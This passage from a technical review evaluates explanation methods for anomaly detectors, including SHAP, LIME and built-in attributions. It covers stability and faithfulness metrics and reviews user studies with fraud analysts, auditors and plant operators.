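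An explanation that never changes has perfect stability, even if it attributes every fault to the same sensor. Randomness in the explainer also affects the measure. If two runs give attributions that differ by 0.1 and the two records are 0.01 apart, the ratio is 10. Jakubowski and colleagues suspect that randomness in the search for counterfactuals caused their poor stability. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) instead measures stability as the average correlation across ten independently generated explanations. A method without randomness would always score 1 on repeated runs for the same record, even if its explanation changed completely for a slightly different record.

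Compactness is 0 when one feature receives all the attribution and 3.74 when all 42 receive equal shares. LIME limited to ten features can't exceed 2.30, so the limit largely determined its good result in advance. A short explanation suits a motor fault, which disturbed a single variable in the simulation. SHAP's explanations of the autoencoders were compact for these faults. A wrong division of the thinning disturbed the most variables, and a short explanation would omit most of them.

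### Adding noise to heartbeats

*Visual Explanations and Perturbation-Based Fidelity Metrics for Feature-Based Models* (Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa, 2024) studies the choice of alteration. It uses 5,000 heartbeats from a patient with heart failure, each recorded as 140 voltage readings. An autoencoder trained on normal heartbeats reconstructed each one, and a small classifier trained on labelled heartbeats used the 140 reconstruction errors to classify each heartbeat as normal or abnormal. The complete model was right 98% of the time.

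They compared SHAP, LIME and the raw reconstruction errors by adding noise to the heartbeats and measuring how much accuracy the model lost as the noise grew. The score is the average loss, from 0 to 1. They tried three ways of distributing the noise over the readings:

- In proportion to importance, so a good explanation should cause a large loss.
- Equally over the most important fifth of the readings and nowhere else, where a large loss is again good.
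- Mostly on the unimportant readings, where a small loss is good.

They also scaled the noise at each point by the size of a reference signal. This was the heartbeat itself, the average normal heartbeat or the average abnormal one. These are some of the results for the first two distributions, where higher is better:

| Heartbeats | Noise | Scaled by | SHAP | LIME | Raw error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
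| Abnormal | Proportional | Average abnormal heartbeat | 0.431 | 0.419 | 0.356 |
| Abnormal | Top fifth | Average abnormal heartbeat | 0.348 | 0.344 | 0.354 |
| Normal | Proportional | Average abnormal heartbeat | 0.461 | 0.399 | 0.348 |
| Normal | Proportional | The heartbeat itself | 0.398 | 0.413 | 0.357 |
| Normal | Top fifth | Average abnormal heartbeat | 0.396 | 0.405 | 0.357 |

Proportional noise scaled by the average abnormal heartbeat separated the three explainers most clearly, probably because it uses every importance value. Adding noise to the top fifth changes 28 readings without weighting them by importance and leaves the other 112 unchanged, so explainers that pick similar readings get similar scores. Noise on the unimportant readings can be nearly uniform. In one version, the researchers scale the importances to a vector of length 1 and subtract each from 1. A typical importance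 is then about 0.08, so most readings receive about 92% of the maximum noise regardless of the explainer.

Mozolewski and colleagues preferred the alterations that produced the largest differences between explainers. But a test that produces large differences can still rank explainers wrongly, and the researchers had no independent evidence of which one was best. Across all 18 combinations of heartbeat type, noise and scaling, SHAP came first in ten, LIME in six and raw error in two. All of LIME's wins were on normal heartbeats. SHAP came first in seven of the nine combinations with abnormal heartbeats, which are the ones that raise alerts.

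The study has no control with random importances. Adding noise to any part of a normal heartbeat can make it look abnormal, much as replacing a value can create an anomaly, so some of the accuracy loss is unrelated to the explanation.

### The sound of a wood planer

In *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (2026), Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues explained alerts from microphones beside an industrial wood planer, where the anomalies were broken, stuck and unevenly thick boards. The researchers turned each ten-second recording into a spectrogram, an image of how loud each pitch is over time, and trained two autoencoders on normal recordings. One was a standard autoencoder, and the other was a masked autoencoder, which learns to rebuild a hidden 30% of each image from the rest. Over five training runs, the standard version detected anomalies slightly better, with an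 average ROC-AUC of 0.885 against 0.864.

They compared six explanation methods, including a map of the raw reconstruction errors and GradSHAP, which estimates SHAP values from slopes. LIME was not among them. They measured faithfulness in four steps:

1. Mark the moments with the largest attributions.
2. Replace those parts of the recording with the autoencoder's own reconstruction, as a stand-in for normal sound.
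3. Run the autoencoder on the altered recording.
4. Compute 1 minus the new error divided by the old one, with a minimum of 0.

The masked autoencoder's explanations scored higher than the standard autoencoder's with every method. Its error map scored highest when only the top 2 to 5% of moments counted.

The test favours error maps. Suppose four moments have errors of 4, 3, 2 and 1, and the autoencoder rebuilds the altered recording as it rebuilt the original. Replacing one moment removes its error from the total of 10. The error map ranks the moment with an error of 4 first and scores 0.4, the highest possible score. A different method could win only if replacing a moment also changed how the autoencoder rebuilt the others. *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI* (Buck, Cosma and colleagues, 2026) tests explanations of machine sounds by altering frequency bands, which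 avoids this particular overlap between the test and the error map as long as the replacement doesn't come from the detector.

In another version of the test, Elrashid and colleagues replaced a whole second only if experts had also marked it as anomalous. This mixes faithfulness with correctness, because an explanation that correctly shows the detector reacting to background noise gets no credit.

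Experts' marks on 46 anomalous recordings provided a separate check. The masked autoencoder's saliency map reached an F1 score of 0.63, and the standard autoencoder's error map reached 0.55. Both scores come from the best of many thresholds tried on the same recordings. The paper does not state how much of each recording the experts marked. If they marked 46%, an explanation that flagged each recording in full would also score 0.63.

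### Faithfulness tests can reverse a ranking

Two reasonable tests can prefer opposite explanations of the same alert. Suppose a detector adds 0.8 to the score if the motor current or the roll torque is abnormal, and 0.2 if the strip width is. All three are abnormal, so the score is 1.0. One explanation names the current and another the width:

| Feature named | Score if only this feature stays abnormal | Score if only this feature returns to normal |
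|---|---|---|
| Motor current | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Strip width | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The current is the better explanation if the test is whether the named feature alone preserves the score, but the width is better if the test is whether the score falls without that feature. This is because the torque keeps the score high when the current returns to normal.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) call these tests sufficiency and comprehensiveness in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. They show that each can reverse the other's ranking, and that both can conflict with a third test, which compares the attributions with the effects of many small or random changes. They argue that "faithful" leaves open which changes to the input matter, so whoever runs the test must justify the choice by the explanation's purpose. An operator who wants to know which single repair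 would lower the score needs the comprehensiveness test. In this example, it would also show that repairing the motor alone does not change the score.

Such conflicts also occur in practice. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes work by Tomsett and colleagues in which several popular faithfulness measures correlated only weakly, and the best method by one measure was often the worst by another.

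### How often explainers disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all thought the attribution values could not be compared between methods.

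The researchers then measured agreement between six methods on classifiers of tabular data, news texts and photographs. These are some of their measures:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common.
- Rank agreement counts only common features that also have the same position.
- Sign agreement counts only common features with the same sign.

Agreement was lower for the news texts than for the tables. In most comparisons on the texts, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words had the same position in both explanations. On photographs divided into marked objects, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well (feature agreement of 0.95). The gradient-based methods, which score individual pixels, hardly agreed in some cases.

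Feature agreement, like accuracy, should be compared with a chance level. For one dataset with seven features, the researchers compared the top five. Any two lists of five from seven share at least three features, so agreement can't fall below 0.60, and the average for random lists is 0.71.

In a second study, 25 people saw pairs of explanations for the same prediction. When they thought the two disagreed, they picked Kernel SHAP in 67% of the cases where it was an option, mostly because of its theory or reputation, because it matched their intuition, or because they habitually used it for tabular data. Of the 14 who had encountered disagreements in their own work, only two mentioned checking with a measure such as faithfulness, while the other 12 relied on personal rules or had no method. Choosing the explanation that fits one's intuition is risky with anomalies, since a detector may have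 raised an alert for a reason nobody expected.

### A detector's own explanation against SHAP

Some detectors produce an explanation along with the anomaly score. TCCM, a neural network for tabular data, learns how normal records move towards a fixed point and scores a new record by its deviation from that movement. The deviation has one component per feature, and the sizes of the components serve as the explanation. *Evaluating the Intrinsic Interpretability of Time-Conditioned Contraction Matching* (Szekeres-Kovács, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, compares these sizes with Kernel SHAP attributions for the same detector.

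She averaged each method's attributions over all the explained records and compared the resulting top ten features. Her main measure, rank-biased overlap, gives more weight to agreement near the top. Cut off at ten ranks, it reaches only 0.65 even for identical lists. The chance levels below follow from the number of features:

| Dataset | Features | Detection, ROC-AUC | Overlap | Overlap expected by chance |
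|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portrait attributes, bald people as anomalies | 39 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Forest cover | 10 | 0.98 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Telescope signals | 10 | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Network traffic | 290 | 0.997 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Szekeres-Kovács calls the agreement moderate on the last three datasets. The agreement is strongest relative to chance on the network traffic, although the overlap there looks smaller than on the two datasets with ten features. On the portraits, the two methods agree no more than random lists would.

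For the portraits, SHAP ranked chubbiness, grey hair and a double chin highest, while the detector's own explanation started with arched eyebrows, a fringe and a blurry image. The detector had never learned that baldness was the anomaly and hardly detected it, so SHAP's list isn't necessarily more faithful just because it sounds more like a description of bald people.

The two explanations also measure different things. The components of the deviation show where the record departs from what the network expected, while SHAP shows which inputs raised the total deviation. A normal reading can have a large deviation because another reading is abnormal, as with raw reconstruction errors. The SHAP values may also have been noisy, since the thesis allowed 500 evaluations per record for up to 290 features, and the library default for 290 features is 2,628. The thesis concludes that a disagreement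 doesn't make one method correct and the other wrong, and recommends the built-in explanation when TCCM detects anomalies well.

### Comparing detectors by their SHAP profiles

Disagreement between attributions can also be useful when one method explains several detectors. Levy, Saves and colleagues (2026) ran Kernel SHAP on 14 detectors and 16 datasets in *Analyzing Shapley Additive Explanations to Understand Anomaly Detection Algorithm Behaviors*. For each pair of detectors, they correlated the attributions for every record and averaged the results. Pairs with similar attributions tended to flag the same records. The correlation between the two kinds of similarity averaged 0.67 across the datasets, ranging from −0.04 to 0.84.

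SHAP's attributions could predict which detectors flag the same records, which would not be possible if they were mostly noise. This is decent evidence that they contain real information about a detector, but it doesn't validate the attribution for any single alert. There are also clear exceptions. The anomaly scores of the isolation forest and COPOD, which judges each feature by how extreme its value is, correlated at 0.90, but their SHAP attributions correlated at only 0.16. Two detectors can rank records almost identically while relying on different features that tend to be unusual together.

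Levy and colleagues hoped to use these differences to combine detectors that complement each other. They tested all 364 groups of three detectors. Diverse attributions helped on 12 of the 16 datasets, but the quality of the individual detectors usually mattered much more.

### Agreement and disagreement as evidence

Two explainers can agree because they share a mistake. For the three pipes, SHAP and integrated gradients give the same attributions for any single normal reference, so a misleading reference makes both explanations misleading. Agreement can also be produced on purpose. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains neural networks to make different explainers agree more, but its training objective doesn't require the explanations to name the right features.

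Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because SHAP can attribute an anomaly to different readings when it uses different normal data as its reference, even though each calculation is exact. An analyst can find the source of a disagreement by repeating each method to see how much its results vary, then giving both methods the same reference data. If they still differ, the analyst can change only the disputed reading and rerun the detector to see how the score responds, but finding out which sensor failed still requires inspecting the pipes.

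## User studies with analysts, auditors and plant operators

Somebody has to act on an alert, for example by inspecting a pipe, blocking a payment or dismissing the alarm. Studies with people can measure four different effects of an explanation:

- Liking: people find the explanation helpful or convincing.
- Understanding: they read it correctly and can say, for example, which feature raised the score.
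- Predicting: they can tell what the model will output for a new record.
- Deciding better: they make more correct decisions, or make them faster.

Users can like an explanation, understand it and use it to predict the detector's behavior, yet still make a bad decision. Given attribution A for the mistyped invoice, an analyst may find it clear, understand that the late hour raised the score, and correctly predict that the detector will flag the next invoice entered near midnight, but still let the overpayment through.

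### Warranty claims at a car manufacturer

Antwarg and colleagues used SHAP to explain the features that an autoencoder reconstructed worst, and tested the method on 15,000 warranty claims with 1,000 features each. They gave a car manufacturer's experts the 114 claims with the highest errors, with a table for each claim. The table listed the poorly reconstructed features and marked in red the features that contributed to each error and in blue those that offset it. The experts used the tables and their existing software to decide which claims to inspect further.

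In over 85% of the claims, the first one to three features explained why the claim was anomalous. Four experts said in interviews that the table showed them where to start and helped more with complicated claims than with common ones. They needed a day to get used to it.

The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether SHAP helped the experts find the reason in the first three of 1,000 features. Nobody reviewed the claims with only the anomaly score or a plain list of the largest errors, which might have led the experts to the reasons just as quickly. Raw errors alone determine which badly reconstructed features appear in the table. When Antwarg and colleagues used SHAP to explain the total error instead, its top features were mostly the ones with the largest errors.

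The experts also judged each explanation after seeing it, and a claim with 1,000 values may contain many sets of three that look like a plausible reason for flagging it. Including some tables with randomly chosen features would have shown how easily the experts accepted an explanation. The 85% counts explanations rather than decisions, and a rare but legitimate repair can have a clear explanation, so the figure does not show that the experts found more fraud or mistakes.

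### Operators rate hypothetical lists

Fung and colleagues surveyed seven people who work with industrial control systems, including security engineers, a consultant and a supervisor of unmanned vehicle operators. All had used rule-based anomaly detection, and four had used machine learning. They saw a sample list of sensors and actuators, with attribution scores, for an attack on the SWaT water plant. They then rated the usefulness of lists with different lengths and different chances of omitting the manipulated component, from 1 (not at all useful) to 5 (extremely useful).

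Each cell gives that chance, followed by the average rating:

| Features listed | Often omitted | Sometimes omitted | Rarely omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70%: 1.29 | 40%: 2.00 | 20%: 2.86 |
| 5 | 50%: 1.57 | 30%: 2.57 | 10%: 4.14 |
| 10 | 40%: 1.57 | 20%: 2.86 | 5%: 4.29 |
| 20 | 30%: 2.14 | 10%: 3.14 | 5%: 4.43 |
| All 34 | | | 0%: 2.43 |

Only lists of 5 to 20 features that rarely omitted the right feature scored above 4, and no method in the study was that accurate. For one of the networks on SWaT, the first column roughly matched raw-error ranking, and the second roughly matched the best combination of methods. Realistic lists therefore scored between 1.29 and 3.14.

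Fung and colleagues concluded that operators prefer lists of 10 to 20 features, but the longer lists were also less likely to omit the right feature. At a 10% chance of omission, the list of five scored 4.14 and the list of 20 scored 3.14. This comparison is also imperfect, because 10% was the lowest rate for five features but the middle one for 20, and participants may have rated each list relative to others of the same length. With seven participants, one person changing a rating from 1 to 5 would move an average by 0.57.

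The comments help to explain the ratings. Three participants complained of false alarms that sent operators on "wild goose chases", and two said that operators and organisations were unlikely to trust models with high error rates. Others said they would use the lists to see how components are connected or to choose the next diagnostic test. Nobody had to diagnose an attack, so the survey shows what participants expect to find useful but not whether it would help them.

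### Auditors compare rankings with their own

Gnoss, Schultz and Tropmann-Frick (2022), in *XAI in the Audit Domain*, asked nine auditors to judge explanations of an autoencoder that flags unusual accounting entries. The data were 6,643 entries from a food company's revenue account. They trained a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network to reproduce the autoencoder's labels, and used SHAP to explain the neural network. This gave three rankings of 19 attributes, such as the amount and the posting key (a code for the type of entry).

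The auditors ranked the same attributes themselves and then rated statements from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. They considered machine learning useful for audits, but their average rating for how well the rankings matched their expectations was about 3. They also said they had gained new insights, for example from the high ranks of the posting key and the transaction code, which are technical fields in which people find it hard to see patterns.

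A surprising ranking may be a discovery or a mistake, and the auditors' ratings can't show which. The three methods also disagreed. Logistic regression and SHAP ranked the posting key highly, while the decision tree gave it no importance. This is probably because two fields contain the same information. In the logistic regression, one posting key and the marker for debit entries had exactly the same weight, which suggests that they always occur together. Once a tree has split on one, splitting on the other adds nothing. An auditor who saw only the tree would wrongly conclude that the autoencoder ignores posting keys.

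### Can people read LIME and SHAP correctly?

Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, tested understanding and prediction with 46 people who had a background in data science or machine learning. LIME explanations were shown to 24 of them and SHAP explanations to 22. The model was a neural network that sorted Boston homes into low, medium and high prices from five features, not an anomaly detector. The researchers renamed the features F1 to F5 because people in a pilot had relied on what they already knew, for example about crime rates, instead of reading the explanations. Analysts at work see the real feature names, so they may also rely on prior knowledge.

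Participants studied three homes with explanations of the model's predictions, then answered questions about how the features affected the prediction for two new homes. They gained two points for a correct answer and lost one for a wrong answer. The average score was 13.7 for SHAP and 11.4 for LIME, but the difference was not significant. With SHAP, the score fell from 8.2 for a home that the model classified confidently to 5.6 for a less certain one. This drop is a concern for anomaly detection because analysts often need the most help with records close to the alert threshold.

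Participants also judged their own understanding poorly. Of the 20 asked, 15 found the less certain home easier, but none of those 15 answered its questions correctly.

Next, participants predicted the model's output for two homes that it had misclassified. They were right in 15 of 44 attempts with SHAP and 20 of 48 with LIME. Random guessing among three prices would be right a third of the time. After seeing explanations of other misclassified homes and of contrasting examples, participants were right in 23 of 44 attempts with SHAP and 31 of 48 with LIME. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because the homes and questions were the same as before.

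Some difficulties came from the charts. SHAP's charts rescaled their axes, so a long bar could represent a tiny contribution, and several participants thought those features were important. LIME users were confused when two similar homes had different ranges for the same feature.

*SoK* (2022), a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, reports that LIME gave very low weights to every feature for almost all the network connections the researchers examined. They took this to mean that LIME had little confidence in the predictions, but an analyst might misread it as a sign that similar connections should have the same label. LIME and SHAP both produce a list of weighted features, but users need to interpret the two lists differently.

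### Students check alerts with and without SHAP

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) measured participants' decisions. Tasks such as fraud detection motivated the study, but the 159 participants were mostly students, and the models were random forests trained on labelled data.

In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged whether the model was right about people it had predicted to earn over $50,000 a year. They saw each of ten cases twice, first with the model's confidence score and five features, then with SHAP values as well. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. An equivalence test supported the conclusion that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points. On a separate set of cases, they rated their mental effort at 4.7 out of 9 without SHAP and 4.8 with it.

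The second experiment had 57 participants, mainly graduate students, and used predictions of school mathematics grades from 13 features. Each participant saw SHAP values for half the cases. SHAP had no significant effect on accuracy or effort, and the time measurements did not meet the assumptions of the planned analysis.

SHAP changed what people paid attention to. In one case, 11 of 29 participants mentioned the number of absences when SHAP highlighted it, compared with 2 of 20 without SHAP. In written reflections on the first experiment, participants said they took an intuitive explanation as evidence that the prediction was right, and trusted it less when the explanation seemed odd. The tasks were small enough for people to check every feature themselves, which an analyst with hundreds of fields can't do.

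### Fraud analysts at an online retailer

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, ran the first of two experiments with the same three professional fraud analysts. An online retailer's random forest, trained on known frauds, approves low-risk purchases and rejects high-risk ones automatically. The analysts review the purchases in between. In the experiment, they first saw only the purchase data, then also the model's score, and finally also the six most important features according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a simpler method for tree models:

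| Information shown | Purchases | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 35.9% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 25.0% | 44.6 |
| With LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 27.0% | 50.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 25.6% | 43.0 |
| With SHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 31.1% | 45.7 |

The score made the analysts faster but less accurate. Accuracy was higher with every kind of explanation than with the score alone, but not significantly, and the analysts were still most accurate without the model. The study's design may have caused the drop in accuracy, because the researchers selected the purchases so that half were fraudulent, while the real share was about 15% according to the later experiment. A score calibrated to the real share would underestimate the risk in this sample, and analysts who trusted it would approve too many purchases.

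The analysts gave LIME the lowest rating for helping them decide faster. LIME's explanations used only 34 of the 111 available features, and 90% of them included the same feature. Explanations that barely change between purchases give an analyst little reason to treat the purchases differently.

In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the real share of fraud and 500 purchases per condition. The analysts could now also pass a doubtful purchase to a senior colleague, as in their normal work. The two teams overlap, so the study is more a correction of the earlier design than an independent replication.

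They also added two placebos, one showing randomly chosen features and the other showing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

The researchers measured the share of possible revenue that the retailer lost to analysts' mistakes. They counted a legitimate purchase of 100 dollars as 400 dollars of possible revenue because they expected the customer to spend another 300 later. Blocking it by mistake costs 80 dollars, and approving a fraudulent purchase of 100 dollars costs 300. For example, two analysts might each judge eight of ten 100-dollar purchases correctly when two of the ten are fraudulent. An analyst who blocks both frauds and two legitimate purchases loses 160 of 3,200 dollars, or 5%. An analyst who blocks one fraud and one legitimate purchase loses 380 dollars, or 12%.

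| Information shown | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Frauds caught | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51.3 |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 67.3 |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 65.6 |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 57.7 |
| With random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56.3 |
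| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62.2 |

This time the score improved both speed and accuracy. The times include a ten-minute penalty for every purchase an analyst passed on, and about 22 of the 28 seconds saved came from analysts passing on fewer purchases. Accuracy is a poor guide here because approving every purchase would have been right about 85% of the time.

None of the explanation methods significantly changed revenue lost, accuracy or frauds caught compared with the score alone, and SHAP and TreeInterpreter made the analysts significantly slower. The analysts decided about as well with random or irrelevant features as with real explanations.

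Yet the real explanations made the analysts more confident. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. They were less confident with the placebos than with the real explanations, so they could apparently tell that something was wrong, but their decisions hardly changed.

The experiment can't rule out that the explanations did harm. Each condition contained only about 75 frauds, so a drop from 49% to 39% in the share caught could be chance or a real effect. The order of the conditions may also have mattered, because SHAP came first among the explanations and the placebos last, and by then the analysts may have learned to ignore the explanations. One analyst mentioned in an interview no longer using explanations that made no sense. Another checked each explanation against the data, which takes time.

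The models in all these decision experiments were trained on labelled examples. A fraud model's score summarises many past frauds, so the analyst already learns roughly what they need from it. An isolation forest's score shows only that a record is unusual, so an explanation could add more to it, but these experiments can't show whether it does.

### Explanations written by language models

Many newer systems replace attribution charts with text. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a deployed detector of money mules, people whose bank accounts criminals use to move money. The analysts found SHAP charts slow to read because they had to know how the model defined its features. A language model now turns the attributions into sentences, for example that deposits have suddenly risen above the account's usual level. The analysts said this helped them form a first hypothesis faster,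 but the paper gives no measurements of their speed or decisions.

Users often rate such texts highly, but they can do so even when the detector is weak. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) describes LogPrompt, which uses a language model to find and explain anomalies in computer logs. Six experts rated its explanations between 4.19 and 4.50 out of 5, although its F1 score for detecting anomalies in incoming logs was at most 0.45. The survey also cites HuntGPT, which combines an intrusion detector, attributions and a chat interface, and which cut investigation time by 37% in a small evaluation. *AnomalyExplainerBot* (Balasubramanian, Kankanamge and colleagues, 2025) reports that users found its chatbot easy to use and understood log anomalies better with it.

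In a large experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared explanations of varying persuasiveness with an AI prediction alone. The explanations made no meaningful difference to the accuracy of people's decisions, however persuasive they were. Exploratory analyses suggested that the more persuasive explanations may have slowed people down and made it harder for them to tell correct predictions from wrong ones. The task was general classification rather than anomaly detection, but analysts also need to recognise when an alert is wrong.

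*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, in place of people to judge whether a prediction would be higher, lower or similar for another case. They were right 58% of the time with SHAP values and a written explanation and 53% with SHAP values alone, a difference that was not significant. Always answering "higher" would have been right 47% of the time. People may use written explanations differently, so this is weak evidence about analysts.

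Text can also go beyond what the attributions support. SHAP values may show that an account's deposits rose, while the text adds that the owner is probably laundering money. *Detecting Time Series Anomalies Like an Expert* (2026), which presents a method for generating written reports on anomalies in a single signal, warns that overconfident reports may lead to needless interventions or missed incidents. It advises checking reports against the evidence and not inferring outside causes from the signal alone.

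### Is the effect on decisions all that matters?

Jesus and colleagues argue that researchers should judge explanations by how well people perform real tasks with them. An explanation can be faithful, stable and easy to read without helping anyone. Amarasinghe and colleagues add that easier substitutes for such tests can mislead, citing experiments by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in which neither people's ratings of explanations nor their ability to predict a model's output indicated how well they would do on the actual task.

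To show what explanations add, a user study also has to compare the model with explanations against the model alone. In a study that Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise, five anaesthetists anticipated low blood oxygen better with a model and SHAP explanations than with neither. The study did not include the model alone, so SHAP may have contributed nothing.

The main objection to user studies is that a wrong explanation can persuade people. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani found that explanations could lead users to trust biased models. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* reports "confidence-inflation" among 37 people, including five fraud analysts, who used different versions of Shapley values in 3,735 interactions. Many of them knew machine learning and Shapley values well, so inexperience doesn't explain the effect.

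This is a strong argument against relying on ratings, but a weaker one against measuring decisions when the right answer is known, because people who believe a wrong explanation will then make more mistakes. The study must include false alarms, however. Suppose 20 of 100 alerts are real, and a persuasive explanation changes an analyst's decisions as follows:

| | Real alerts confirmed | False alarms dismissed | Correct decisions |
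|---|---|---|---|
| Without the explanation | 14 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 78 of 100 |
| With the explanation | 18 of 20 | 52 of 80 | 70 of 100 |

A study limited to real anomalies would report an improvement from 70% to 90%, although the explanation made the analyst worse overall.

Testing analysts' decisions can show which explanation to give them, but not which one describes the detector accurately. Attribution B was unfaithful, yet it was the one that would have prevented the overpayment.

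Such tests also take a lot of analysts' time. A study would need about 390 frauds per condition to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of frauds caught from 49% to 59%. At the retailer's 15% fraud rate, that is roughly 2,600 purchases, or about 36 hours of work at 51 seconds each, for every explanation method. If only 1% of the alerts were real, it would take about 39,000 alerts per method. Researchers can't run an experiment of that size for every choice of reference data, so they need quicker tests to decide which explanations are worth showing to analysts.
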